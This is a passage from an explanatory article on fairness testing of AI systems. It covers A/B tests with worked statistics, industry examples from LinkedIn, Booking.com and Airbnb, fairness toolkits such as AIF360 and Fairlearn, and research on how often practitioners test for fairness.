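2. Software assigns each visitor at random to the old version or the new one. These two sets of visitors are the *arms* of the test.
3. Both versions run at the same time, so that a holiday or a change in interest rates affects both arms.
4. The bank compares the outcome in the two arms. Only chance decided who saw which version, so if the difference is too large to be chance, the new version caused it.

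To test for fairness, the bank also has to know which group each visitor belongs to and estimate the effect within each group. The outcome it measures has to matter to users. Clicks are a poor choice, because people may click more when the offers are confusing. Even taking out a loan is a bad outcome for someone who can't repay it.

Suppose each arm has 100,000 visitors, of whom 5,000 are over 70.

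| | Old version | New version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or younger | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| Over 70 | 10% | 8% | −2 points |
| Everyone | 10% | 11.8% | +1.8 points |

An ordinary A/B test would report only the last row, and the bank would probably release the new version. The fairness test reports the difference between the two effects:

(new rate − old rate for people over 70) − (new rate − old rate for everyone else) = −2 − 2 = −4 points

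Its standard error is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) / n over the four combinations of group and version, where p is the rate and n the number of people. Here it is 0.59 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.2 to −2.8 points.

The bank can conclude that the new version made things worse for people over 70, but not that their age was the reason, because the software randomized only which version each visitor saw. Older visitors may, for example, have older phones, on which the new offers load slowly.

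The answer can also depend on how the bank expresses the effects. If the rate rises from 20% to 24% for men and from 10% to 13% for women, men gain more in percentage points (4 against 3), but women gain more in relative terms (30% against 20%). *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques, 2022) proposes a measure of distance from parity for LinkedIn. For two groups with averages a and b, it simplifies to ((a − b) / (a + b))², which is 0 when the groups are equal and 1 when one group has everything. In this example it falls from 0.11 to 0.09, so by this measure the new version brings women and men closer together.

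### Looser uses of the term

In the South American study by de Souza Santos and colleagues, one participant said their team uses A/B tests to check whether a model is "presenting a bias for a particular group of users". The quotation doesn't show whether the team randomly assigned real users to versions. De Souza Santos and colleagues describe A/B testing as comparing a model's behaviour under varying conditions, which would also fit a paired test.

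In the study by Boufaied and colleagues, a participant whose team rephrased its chatbot queries many times also said that the team judged fairness "through A/B tests". The participant appears to have meant matched queries, which involve no random assignment or live users. Boufaied and colleagues classify the answer as limited or absent evaluation of fairness.

An A/B test can show that an update made a chatbot less useful to Muslims, but not whether the chatbot treats a Muslim and an otherwise identical Christian alike. Matched queries can reveal that difference in treatment, though they don't show whether either group is worse off in real use. A team that uses the same name for both methods may run only one and think it has done both.

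Companies that run A/B tests often don't use them to measure fairness. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), which reviewed studies on reducing bias in recommendations, found that 54% of them measured only performance. Studies that used A/B tests or came from industry were the most likely to use performance metrics.

### How many users a group needs

Suppose the bank wants to be able to detect a rise from 10% to 12% among people over 70. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% *power*). The number of people over 70 it needs in each arm is

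n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88] / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. A bank needs about 3,800 visitors in each arm to compare overall rates. If people over 70 are 5% of visitors, it needs about 77,000 in each arm to get enough of them to compare their rates.

Detecting a smaller difference takes far more people. If the rate rises to 12% for everyone else and to 11% for people over 70, the difference between the effects is 1 point, and the bank needs about 311,000 visitors in each arm to detect it. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of visitors needed. This calculation is for one group, and a large recommender system may have thousands.

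Even very large companies run short of data for small groups. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment at the travel site Booking.com, with 18.5 million sessions in each arm, in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*. Between January and March 2020, the company offered some users a free benefit to encourage them to complete a hotel booking. It wanted to know how the effect varied by country, which is not a protected attribute in the Netherlands, where the company is based. It left out countries with fewer than 10,000 sessions.

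Booking.com already had a machine-learning model that predicted the effect on each user. Averaging those predictions by country gives estimates of group effects without a large sample, but Persson and colleagues found that these estimates varied much less between countries than the effects measured in the experiment. The model had learned mostly from the largest countries, so its estimates for the others were too close to the overall average. For the five largest countries, which supplied over 75% of the sessions, the error was at most 1 standard deviation of the measured country effects. For the smallest, it ranged from about −2 to over +4 standard deviations.

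A company that relied on such a model to check for unfairness would tend to conclude that a change affects everyone about equally, and its conclusions would be least reliable for minorities. But the measured effects for small groups are noisy too, so replacing every prediction with the measurement can make the estimates less accurate. Persson and colleagues recommend moving each prediction only part of the way toward the measurement. If b is the model's error for a group and σ is the standard error of the measured effect, the best fraction to correct is b² / (b² + σ²). For an error of 2 points, that is 94% when σ is 0.5 points and 50% when σ is 2 points. The company has to estimate b from the same noisy data, so it should check the correction on held-out data.

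### When both versions are equally unfair

An A/B test measures the effect of a change, so it can't detect unfairness that both versions share. Suppose that with either the old or the new program, 12% of younger visitors get a loan but only 6% of visitors over 70 do, because both programs hide the best offers from older visitors. Switching programs changes neither rate, so the test finds no difference between the effects on the two groups.

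The bank can see the 6-point gap by comparing the groups within one arm. But that is an ordinary group fairness metric, and random assignment doesn't help to explain the gap. Perhaps fewer people over 70 want a loan. To find out whether the program causes the gap, the bank could build a version that shows everybody the same offers and test it against the current one. If the gap is narrower with the new version, the choice of offers was at least part of the cause.

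This makes A/B tests better at checking a fix than at discovering that one is needed. LinkedIn used one to check a fix to "People Also Viewed", a list of profiles that appears beside the profile a member is reading. According to *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023), the company first found in stored data that women attracted more connections than men with the same score from the model, so the women's scores were too low. Adjusting the scores by gender closed the gap in those data. In the A/B test that followed, the adjusted model also had a smaller gap with real users, and actions such as clicking on a recommended profile rose by 2%.

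LinkedIn then checked whether showing more women's profiles had exposed women to unwanted contact. Women accepted 23.4% of connection requests under the new version, up from 20.3%. They replied to 30.6% of messages, down from 31.3%, and reported 46 requests per million instead of 47. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues conclude that the change had no unintended consequences.

The figures on reports only weakly support this. Detecting a fall from 47 to 46 per million with 80% power would take about 730 million requests per arm. With 10 million per arm, the test would often miss a 10% increase in reports. The published figures also cover only contact with women, so they show an effect within one group, not a difference between groups.

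### Measuring inequality without group labels

Companies often don't know their users' race, disability or even gender. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, avoided this problem at LinkedIn by measuring inequality among all users in each arm. They used the *Atkinson index*, which economists developed for comparing incomes:

A = 1 − (average of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) / (average of x)

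Here x is the outcome for each user, such as visits per week, and ε (which can't be 1 in this version of the formula) is how much the company dislikes inequality. Suppose ε is 0.5 and two versions of a website both average two visits per user. In the first version, every user visits twice, so the index is 0. In the second, half the users visit four times and the other half never visit, so the average square root of x is 1 and the index is 1 − 1² / 2 = 0.5. A company with this ε would rate the second version the same as one with half as many visits, spread equally.

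LinkedIn applied the index to thousands of experiments over more than a year, and staff met monthly with the owners of the experiments that had changed inequality most. Changes that had no effect on average often helped some users and hurt others. In one case, a promotion for a feature did not harm the rest of the site on average but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually dropped it.

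In another experiment, LinkedIn told active job seekers about suitable vacancies within minutes. This reduced inequality, and engagement rose by 6.72% among members with weak professional networks and 2.66% among those with strong ones. For confidentiality, LinkedIn multiplied the figures by a random number before publishing them, so neither percentage is the true effect. If it used the same number for both, the ratio of about 2.5 to 1 is still correct.

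The index can't replace group labels, because it doesn't show which group is better off. If the users who visit four times are all men and those who never visit are all women, the index is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if the men and women were switched. The index can also mislead if the test leaves people out. A change offered only to fairly active members may reduce inequality among them while widening the gap between them and everyone else, so Saint-Jacques and colleagues also estimate the effect on the whole site.

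Where labels are necessary, a company may be able to limit who can see them. *Measuring Discrepancies in Airbnb Guest Acceptance Rates Using Anonymized Demographic Data* (2022) describes a system for comparing how often hosts accept guests perceived as white and guests perceived as Black. Perceived race is the relevant label because a host who discriminates acts on an impression of the guest's race. In the paper's analysis, anonymised data still gave enough statistical power to measure whether an intervention narrowed the gap in acceptance rates.

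Missing labels also make it harder to check that the arms are comparable. In advertising tests on Meta's platforms, the users who enter the two arms can differ. According to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), advertisers can generally check for such differences only by gender and age. An advertiser comparing two job adverts might therefore not notice that one had reached mostly people in richer areas.

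### Effects that fade or spread

Most A/B tests are short, and the first few weeks can be unrepresentative. Friedberg and colleagues report on a LinkedIn programme of more than 100 experiments in 2021 that aimed to make members visit more often. The company excluded 2% of members from every experiment as a comparison group. An automatic alert, based on data from 22 October to 7 November, showed that the programme had moved women and men further from parity.

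To find out why, the researchers used a *causal tree*, an algorithm that repeatedly splits users into the groups that responded most differently. Active women and men had responded similarly. Among members who had stopped using the site, men were coming back more, while women were visiting even less. By January 2022 the effect on parity had faded, though the estimates were still slightly negative. LinkedIn had made further changes by then, so it is unclear whether those changes reduced the effect or it would have faded anyway. A test that ended in November would have overstated the lasting harm, and other tests could end before harm appears.

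*Interference*, where the version one person sees affects other people, is a more awkward problem. The calculations above assume it doesn't happen, but users often compete for the same jobs, rooms or attention. Suppose a job site has 1,000 women in each arm, and employers have 200 interviews to give them. If they all had the old version, 100 women in each arm would get an interview. The new version makes the women who use it more visible, so they get 120 interviews and the others get 80. The test shows an interview rate of 12% with the new version and 8% with the old. Once every woman has the new version, the rate returns to 10%, because there are still only 200 interviews.

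LinkedIn's test of People Also Viewed had a related flaw. The company assigned each person reading profiles to a version, so the same woman could appear with an adjusted score to one reader and an unadjusted score to another. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge this and call their figures on requests and messages a reasonable heuristic. A company can reduce interference by assigning whole cities or job markets to one version, but this leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

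### Testing on people who might be harmed

An A/B test can show that a version harms a group only if the version harms some people in that group during the test. LinkedIn gave its repair to some members and counted the complaints to learn whether the repair led to more unwanted contact. Its framework requires the benefits of such a change to clearly outweigh the risks before everyone gets it, but the women in the test faced those risks first. People in A/B tests usually don't know they are in one.

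Keeping the old version can harm users too. Once a company has good evidence that its current system underrates women, every extra week of testing leaves the women in the control arm with scores that are too low.

A company can first run paired tests and compare groups on stored data, so that obviously unfair versions never reach users. It can also give the new version to a small share of people. If the bank gave it to 1% of visitors, about 2,100 people over 70 would have to use it to detect the rise from 10% to 12%, compared with 3,800 in an even split. But the bank would need about 4.2 million visitors in total instead of 154,000, which could take a smaller bank years. Because wrongly refusing a loan can be serious, staff could also review each refusal by the new version before it takes effect, although the test would then measure the program and the staff together.

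## Software tools for fairness testing

A team can write most of the tests described so far in a few dozen lines of code, but rewriting them for every project is slow and makes mistakes more likely. The team can instead adapt general AI tools such as language models, install a fairness toolkit that calculates group metrics and includes methods meant to reduce gaps, or try one of the research programs that generate tests.

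### GPT models and "data detox"

Teams at the South American company relied on general-purpose tools. Participants told de Souza Santos and colleagues about GANs, adjusted GPT models and "data detox" techniques. No fairness toolkit appears in the published quotations about tools. Teams used the GANs to create artificial examples of people missing from the datasets, which can help a team prepare a test but is not itself a test.

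One participant said the team "made GPT adjustments" so that the language model could better capture the diversity of the data and "avoid exclusion patterns". An adjustment could be anything from an extra sentence in the model's instructions to retraining on new examples. An exclusion pattern could mean that the model's answers leave out a group or serve it badly. The quotation describes a repair, but doesn't show how the team found the problem or checked that the adjustment had fixed it.

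The same participant mentioned a GPT that makes new registrations easier by looking for similarities between approved projects. De Souza Santos and colleagues see such models as a way to find trends that may contribute to bias, but this one could easily spread bias. Suppose the projects are proposals from schools, and past reviewers favoured large city schools. A GPT that steers new proposals towards the approved ones will reinforce that preference. To detect the preference, the team would have to compare approved proposals with rejected ones, and the participant mentioned only approved ones.

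A language model can carry out a fairness check, but someone has to check the model too. Suppose a company uses one to find condescending replies in its customer-service records, which contain 100 such replies to customers over 70 and 100 to customers with disabilities. If the model finds 90 of the replies to older customers and 60 of those to customers with disabilities, the company will wrongly conclude that older customers receive more of them. To discover the error, staff would have to read a random sample of the records, including ones the model didn't flag.

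"Data detox" has no standard meaning. The participant who used the phrase said it reduces bias, especially in data with "negative connotations", so the team was probably deleting or rewriting text that links groups of people with negative words. A crude filter that deletes every sentence containing an insult could do harm, because it would also delete people's descriptions of being insulted.

### The loan program in two toolkits

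The best-known fairness toolkits are AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), which IBM developed, and Fairlearn. Both are free Python libraries. According to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Fairlearn began at Microsoft Research and is now a community project. It focuses on two kinds of harm to groups: unfair allocation, such as refusing loans, and poor quality of service, such as failing to recognise faces.

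Suppose the bank tests its program with AIF360, using the earlier example of 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. It has to supply:

1. a table of the applicants with their recorded outcomes, all as numbers;
2. a copy of the table with the program's decisions in place of the outcomes;
3. the name of the sensitive column, and which value marks the "privileged" group;
4. which outcome counts as favourable.

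Fairlearn needs only three columns: the outcomes, the decisions and each person's group. The bank doesn't have to say which group is privileged.

Both toolkits report the 20-point gap in approval rates, but their summaries of the error rates differ. The program's recall is 40 points lower in group B, and its false-positive rate is the same in both groups. AIF360's *average odds difference* is the mean of the two gaps, 20 points. Fairlearn's *equalized odds difference* is the larger gap, 40 points. If the bank had set a limit of 25 points without naming the formula, the program would pass in AIF360 and fail in Fairlearn.

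The average can also hide a problem completely. If group B's recall were 20 points lower and its false-positive rate 20 points higher, the average odds difference would be zero, even though the program made both kinds of mistake more often in group B.

Neither toolkit can detect whether the bank has described its data correctly. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces code from a public project that used AIF360 to look for ethnic bias in the Metropolitan Police's use of force. The outcome is whether the person had a weapon, and the developer entered 1 as the favourable value. If 1 means the person had a weapon, the toolkit will treat a group as better off when police more often record its members as armed.

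Another line of the code subtracts 0.5 from the ratio between the groups' rates and ignores the sign. A model with equal rates has a ratio of 1 and would score 0.5, while a model that gave one group half the other's rate would score 0, which looks ideal. Das and colleagues don't show what the developer did with this figure. The software gives no warning because the arithmetic is valid.

### Choosing a repair

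If the bank finds a gap, both toolkits offer ways to reduce it. The table follows the list that Das and colleagues compiled.

| When it applies | AIF360 | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: change the data | Reweighing, disparate impact remover and two others | Correlation remover |
| During training: change how the model learns | Exponentiated gradient, grid search, adversarial debiasing, prejudice remover and two others | Exponentiated gradient, grid search |
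| After training: change the decisions | Equalized odds, calibrated equalized odds, reject option classification | Equalized odds |

*Reweighing* is the easiest to follow by hand. It makes some training examples count for more than others, using the formula

weight = (share in the group × share with the outcome) / share with both

Suppose the training data contain 900 past borrowers from group A, of whom 450 repaid, and 100 from group B, of whom 20 repaid. Overall, 47% repaid. Each repayer in group B gets a weight of (10% × 47%) / 2% = 2.35, and each defaulter in group B gets (10% × 53%) / 8% = 0.66. In group A, repayers get 0.94 and defaulters get 1.06. After weighting, repayers make up 47% of each group, so the model is less likely to associate group B with default.

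Reweighing helps only if the groups' recorded outcomes differ. If half of each group had repaid, as in the bank's test data, every weight would be 1 and reweighing would change nothing, even though the program's recall differs by 40 points between the groups.

Fairlearn's method for changing decisions takes a trained model and sets a separate cutoff score for each group. This could close the gap in recall directly, but the bank would have to know every new applicant's group. Changing an applicant's race could then change the decision, which would break the bank's other fairness condition, so a repair for group fairness can make a program fail a paired test it used to pass.

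Many repairs have an adjustable strength. Das and colleagues describe a public credit-scoring project in which the developer ran AIF360's *prejudice remover*, which adds a penalty for discrimination during training, at eight strengths from 1 to 150. The toolkit produces a model for each strength, and someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between groups.

### Tools that nobody maintains

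Without updates, software soon stops working with newer versions of the libraries it depends on. In *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025) collected 62 free fairness tools from the code-sharing site GitHub. As of 2024, only 32% were active, meaning their code had changed within the past year.

Research tools seem to be in worse condition. Nguyen and colleagues tried to install and use the 41 fairness testing tools in their list. They allowed two hours for each, to imitate a professional tester looking for a tool. They rejected tools with outdated programming languages, conflicts between required packages, broken links or inadequate instructions, but accepted poorly documented ones if the accompanying research paper was enough to get them running.

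Five of the 41 passed: LTDD, Fairea, scikit-fairness, FairRepair and RULER. Only RULER appears in the list as a generator of test inputs, so a tester who wanted a program to write tests had almost nothing to choose from. Aequitas, the test generator from 2018, did not pass. (An audit toolkit from the University of Chicago has the same name but calculates group metrics.)

Even these five tools had serious limits. All required some knowledge of programming and machine learning. LTDD can examine only one sensitive attribute at a time, and FairRepair is slow on large datasets. Nguyen and colleagues found no recent updates to four of the five, which dated from 2021 or 2022. The fifth, scikit-fairness, had regular updates, good documentation and support for a wider range of datasets.

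Scikit-fairness is probably an older name for Fairlearn. Das and colleagues left it out of their study because its GitHub page said it had been renamed Fairlearn. If so, the best tool in the evaluation was an established toolkit that was well maintained in 2024.

AIF360 was also among the 41 tools but not among the five, which is odd because Nguyen and colleagues list it as one of the packages they installed to run LTDD. They don't explain why they rejected each tool. Two hours is a realistic limit for a tester who is browsing, but a bank choosing software for all its lending models could spend weeks and would probably get more of the 41 to work.

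### Who uses the toolkits

In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners knew little about fairness toolkits before 2022. Since 2023, researchers have found practitioners using them in daily work, often to audit products, and adapting them to their own systems. Practitioners praised the toolkits because they didn't have to write everything from scratch.

In March 2025, Das and colleagues searched GitHub for public projects that used any of 13 fairness libraries, including AIF360 and Fairlearn. They found 204, after excluding projects that only mentioned a library or imported it without using it. About 71% were tutorials, experiments and other projects for learning the tools. The other 60 dealt with practical problems such as credit approval and predicting illness.

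Of those 60, 83% used what Das and colleagues call *utility metrics*, such as the number of false positives, and only 17% directly used group fairness metrics. None used a metric for individual fairness or for subgroups defined by several attributes. Some projects in the 83% may have tested fairness well, because a developer can count false positives separately for women and men. Others may have measured nothing relevant. In one example, the only library function the developer used converts a file of comments into another format.

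Das and colleagues also collected 4,212 bug reports, questions and comments about the libraries. People asked about installation problems and errors, as with any software, but also about which method to use and what fairness means in their situation.

The two accounts are compatible, since toolkits may be routine for specialists at large companies and still unfamiliar to most other teams. Companies keep most of their code private, so GitHub data can't be used to count how many use a toolkit. The review doesn't estimate what share of companies use toolkits either, and some of the practitioners in the studies it draws on specialise in fairness.

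### Why people adopt them

*From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 181 software practitioners, most of them in Europe and the United States. Participants rated statements about fairness toolkits on seven-point scales and reported how often they used the toolkits. The researchers estimated how strongly each factor predicted both the intention to use a toolkit and actual use, holding the other factors constant. A coefficient of 0.5 means a rise of one standard deviation in the factor goes with a rise of half a standard deviation in intention or use.

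| Factor | Intention to use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | 0.465 | – |
| Habit | 0.323 | 0.543 |
| Intention to use | – | 0.161 |
| Organisational support | 0.090 (not significant) | 0.091 (not significant) |
| Ease of use | 0.056 (not significant) | – |
| Opinions of colleagues and others | 0.011 (not significant) | – |

People who expected a toolkit to help them in their work were the most likely to intend to use one, while habit was the best predictor of actual use. The paper's figure of 0.543 for habit may be a mistake, since the test statistic and standard deviation reported with it imply about 0.45, but habit would still be the best predictor at that value.

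The link between habit and use is nearly circular, since someone who says that using a toolkit has become a habit will also say that they use it often. Respondents answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether making people use a toolkit regularly for a few months would lead them to keep using it.

Ease of use made no clear difference, which is surprising given how many tools Nguyen and colleagues could not get working. This may be because Voria and colleagues gave priority to people who already knew fairness toolkits well, so their sample probably contains few people who gave up during installation. The result suggests that ease of use matters little to people who have already learned a toolkit, but it is weak evidence about beginners.

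Deng and colleagues cite Voria and colleagues for the finding that fairness testing becomes a habit, especially when organisations support it. If they mean this survey, it doesn't support the part about organisational support, which had no significant link with either intention or use.

### Deleted columns and unexplained metrics

Using a toolkit doesn't guarantee a sensible test. In their 2022 study of how practitioners try to use toolkits, Deng and colleagues report that participants who considered sex a sensitive attribute tried to reduce bias by removing or ignoring it. Other inputs can still act as proxies for sex, so the model may still treat women worse. If the team also deletes the column from its test data, the toolkit can't compare women with men. A team that doesn't want its model to use sex can leave it out of the inputs but should keep it in the test data.

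In a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, many practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without knowing what the metrics meant or whether they were appropriate, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. AIF360 has about 70 metrics, which makes this kind of selective reporting easy.

Experience with a toolkit may not help much. For a bachelor's thesis, *Surfacing Differences in Practices When Building Fair Machine Learning Systems*, Noritsyna (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners, of whom ten had used Fairlearn, ten had used AIF360 and ten had used neither. They described how they would build a model from medical data that the researcher had made sure contained problems, such as missing values and unrepresentative samples. Training or a job in ethics and fairness seemed to affect how they worked more than experience with a toolkit did.

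Thirty interviews are too few to rule out a modest benefit. But several of the experienced participants had worked for the toolkits' developers, which should have made the toolkit users look better than average. Balayn helped supervise the thesis, so the thesis and the 2023 study may share interviews and shouldn't be treated as fully independent evidence.

### What toolkits leave out

A toolkit starts from a table of people and outcomes, after the team has already made many of the decisions that affect fairness. According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners in several studies complained that toolkits mainly evaluate predictions and give little help with exploring data or choosing a model's inputs. Researchers also found a lack of tools for checking data annotation, which means labelling examples for a model to learn from. If annotators more often label the same angry message as a threat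 when they think a Black person wrote it, Fairlearn will use those labels as the correct answers.

Das and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the GitHub projects they studied used a fairness library at the data stage. But methods such as reweighing adjust a finished dataset, so a bank can't use them to learn that "one missed payment" is a poor definition of default, or that it should have collected different data.

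Some tools address early decisions. Deon, one of the 62 that Mim and colleagues examined, is an ethics checklist meant to start discussions within a team. Farsight, which its developers designed in 2024 with ten industry practitioners, helps people prototyping a product with a language model think of harms it might cause. Both could help a team decide what to test, though neither runs a fairness test.

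Fairness toolkits are a poor fit for recommender systems because these systems produce ranked lists. Suppose a shopping site shows ten products, five from small sellers and five from large ones. If a toolkit counts each appearance on the list as a favourable decision, the two groups score equally. But if the small sellers are in positions 6 to 10, and the chance that a shopper looks at a product is proportional to 1 divided by its position, small sellers get only 22% of the attention. Practitioners in the review wanted tools that measure feedback loops and this kind of exposure.

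A chatbot's answers don't fit into a table of decisions, but a team could have people mark 1,000 answers as helpful or unhelpful, then use Fairlearn to compare the rates between groups of users. This would show whether the chatbot fails older people more often, but it would miss a patronising tone in otherwise helpful answers unless the markers also recorded tone. Some problems appear only over a whole conversation, and practitioners told researchers that they lacked tools to evaluate dialogues, inappropriate tone and emotional manipulation.

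Only ten of the 62 tools in the study by Mim and colleagues support language models or other text processing. LangTest, one of the active ones, can run paired tests by changing details such as names and pronouns. CAFFE, the research tool described earlier, also generates pairs of prompts. Both can save a team from writing hundreds of prompts, but people still have to judge whether a difference between two answers is unfair.

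## How far fairness testing is still improvised

A fairness toolkit can calculate metrics, but it doesn't ensure that a team runs the same test each time. To test its loan program consistently, a bank would need a written procedure stating which groups to compare, on which data and by which metric, how large a gap is acceptable, and who can stop a release. A new employee could then repeat the test on next year's version. If a data scientist instead devises a test for one project and nobody writes it down, the practice is *ad hoc*, or improvised.

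Researchers disagree about how much fairness testing is still improvised. De Souza Santos and colleagues concluded that most of the strategies at the South American company were ad hoc and lacked formal guidelines. In the study by Boufaied and colleagues, only two or three of 26 practitioners used metrics designed for fairness. But Deng and colleagues, who reviewed 161 studies, report that since 2023 many practitioners have described established in-house procedures.

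The disagreement is partly about what counts as a procedure. Participants at the South American company gave the researchers test plans and internal documents about bias, so at least some of the work was written down. But a plan written for one project doesn't establish a procedure for others, and the company has more than 70 teams.

### Large companies in 2018

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes what the researchers believed was the first systematic study of how commercial teams deal with fairness. They interviewed 35 people on 25 teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. They found some interviewees through news stories about biased products, so the sample was probably more motivated than average.

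Even so, most of the interviewees' teams had no fairness metrics, and they often looked into fairness only after a customer complained. A software engineer working on image classification said that a team has to release its model, and "then you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

Some teams tried to find problems earlier by meeting to imagine everything that could go wrong. One team listed possible problems with its image-captioning software and tried to build a test set that would reveal them. It found that the software often labelled female doctors as nurses. This is a good method, but it finds only problems that somebody on the team can imagine. Customers later complained that the software misidentified major celebrities from some countries, and a developer admitted that nobody on the team knew what all of those celebrities looked like.

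Teams improvised other tests because they lacked participants or data. A researcher working on chatbots could recruit only 8 or 10 users at a time. If two of the ten belong to a group for which the chatbot fails 30% of the time, and each tries it once, there is a 49% chance that neither sees a failure. A team working on automated hiring had a dataset with names and IP addresses but no record of sex or ethnicity, so it built a program to guess both. The program was buggy, and the team decided not to use it.

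In the survey, 36% of respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all, and 21% said their team prioritised it a lot or a great deal. The researchers asked about a quarter of the respondents whether their team ran automated fairness tests, and only 20% of them, roughly 14 people, said this was very or extremely accurate. About half of those asked said their team had found possible fairness problems. Among the rest, 80% suspected there might be some they hadn't detected.

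Interviewees contrasted this with computer security, where their teams looked for risks before anyone complained. *Towards Integrating Fairness Transparently in Industrial Applications* (2020) proposes borrowing an idea from security software, which recognises known attacks from a growing list of signatures and rules. A company would write down the fairness considerations from each project and use them to plan later ones. After the problem with the doctors, for example, it might add a requirement to compare captions of women and men in the same job for every captioning product. The list would make improvised tests repeatable, but only for problems the company already knows about. According to the paper, new kinds of bias are likely to keep appearing as companies reuse data and models for new purposes.

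### How often developers say they do it

Two later surveys asked developers about their practices. *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering* (Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers that 117 professionals gave in May and June 2023. In most fields, respondents considered fairness less important than qualities such as accuracy and security. The main exception was law, where they ranked fairness above accuracy, though only 17 people answered for law, politics and economics combined.

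The survey can't show how common fairness work is. The researchers asked people without experience of machine learning and fairness not to take part, and removed 32 who said they had never worked on a project where fairness was critical. Among those who remained, 86 of 117 had used at least one formal type of fairness definition in a real project. That share is far higher than Boufaied and colleagues found, and the way participants were selected probably explains much of the difference.

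Some respondents may also have exaggerated their experience. Asked about five fairness tools, 80 reported some experience with a toolkit from the consulting firm PwC, and 70 with AI Fairness 360, one of the best-known free toolkits. It would be surprising if PwC's toolkit were more widely used, so perhaps some people ticked names they had only heard of.

Voria, Sellitto and colleagues, in *Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers’ Perspective*, asked 155 practitioners to rate 28 practices from the research literature. Respondents needed experience with machine learning but not with fairness, so they are closer to ordinary developers. The researchers then grouped practices with similar patterns of answers.

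| How often developers apply the practice | Number of practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average to very high | 4 | Balancing a dataset, searching a dataset for discrimination |
| Average | 12 | Generating sets of fairness tests, adjusting a model's outcomes after training |
| No agreement | 12 | Writing test oracles, comparing models for fairness |

All four practices in the top row concern preparing data. This fits the South American study, in which several participants answered questions about testing by describing how they collected or balanced data. Similarly, in the earlier survey by Holstein and colleagues, 73% of respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem said they had collected more training data.

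The ratings are a rough guide at best. The scale ran from "very low" to "very high" without defining either, so "average" could mean every release to one person and once a year to another. The question also didn't specify whether respondents should rate their own team or developers in general. Because the researchers split the practices among three questionnaires, only about 50 people rated each one.

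One of the four most common practices was multitask learning, which means training a model on several related tasks at once, to improve results for under-represented groups. The technique is fairly specialised, so some respondents may have had something simpler in mind. The researchers conclude that developers think fairness testing has a high impact but that its use "remains limited".

### The review's evidence for established procedures

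Deng and colleagues started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations until they found nothing new. The papers date from 2019 to August 2025, and two-thirds of them appeared in 2023 or later. Three of the review's nine authors, including Holstein, also worked on the 2018 study, so the two works are not fully independent accounts of how the field has changed.

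In the early studies, many participants had never tested for fairness. Testing, when it happened, usually followed a public incident or depended on one enthusiastic employee. Developers discovered biases "by happenstance" or began checking after "water cooler conversations". Some companies told staff to respond to public calamities, and ideally avoid them, rather than search for harmful biases.

For the later period, the review cites seven papers as evidence of established in-house fairness testing. One of them, a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues, is good evidence that many industry practitioners who specialise in fairness had built dedicated pipelines for testing it.

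At least two of the other six give much weaker support. One, the survey of 28 practices, found limited use of fairness testing. The other, Voria and colleagues' survey of toolkit users, measured "habit" in using toolkits, not in following a testing procedure. It was also open to people who weren't working as developers at the time, so it can't show what procedures respondents' employers had.

The review has other evidence that fairness work has become more formal. Companies have created jobs for specialists in responsible AI. Studies from 2020 found that practitioners rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work, but by 2024 data scientists and product managers were adapting checklist items to fit their own projects. Some practitioners had job targets that included documenting how a model performs.

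The most direct comparison over time comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The interviews pointed to a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, which can't be explained by a change in who took part. But the shift is in attitudes, and a team can take fairness seriously without writing down a test.

### Why the studies disagree

Studies probably differ on how common written procedures are mainly because their participants have different jobs. Suppose a company has 1,000 developers, of whom 20 specialise in fairness. If 90% of the specialists and 10% of the others follow a written procedure, the share for the whole company is (18 + 98) / 1,000, or about 12%. A researcher who interviews only specialists will therefore hear about procedures far more often than one who interviews ordinary developers.

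Changes in who gets interviewed could also create the appearance of progress. In 2018 there were few fairness specialists to interview, but researchers can recruit more as companies create such jobs. If 90% of specialists and 10% of other staff report a procedure, then raising the number of specialists in a typical study of 20 people from 2 to 15 would raise the share reporting one from 18% to 70%, even if nobody had changed how they work. Some of the change is surely real, since creating the jobs is itself a change, but the review's evidence can't separate the two effects.

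A company's size and business also matter. The review found that start-ups find it harder than large technology companies to get support for this work. The South American company has 1,200 employees and is not a start-up, but it builds different products for different clients. A fairness test for hand recognition is of little use to a team building models for the energy sector, so the company may gain less from a shared procedure than one that updates the same product every month.

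Size alone isn't enough, however, because the companies in the 2018 study were already large. At the recommender-system companies that Yan and colleagues studied, which are among the largest in the world, most projects went through the same phases, including comments from a fairness team, but engineers wrote new metrics for each project. A fairness team member and an engineer on the same product could therefore give different but honest accounts, one of an established process and the other of improvising.

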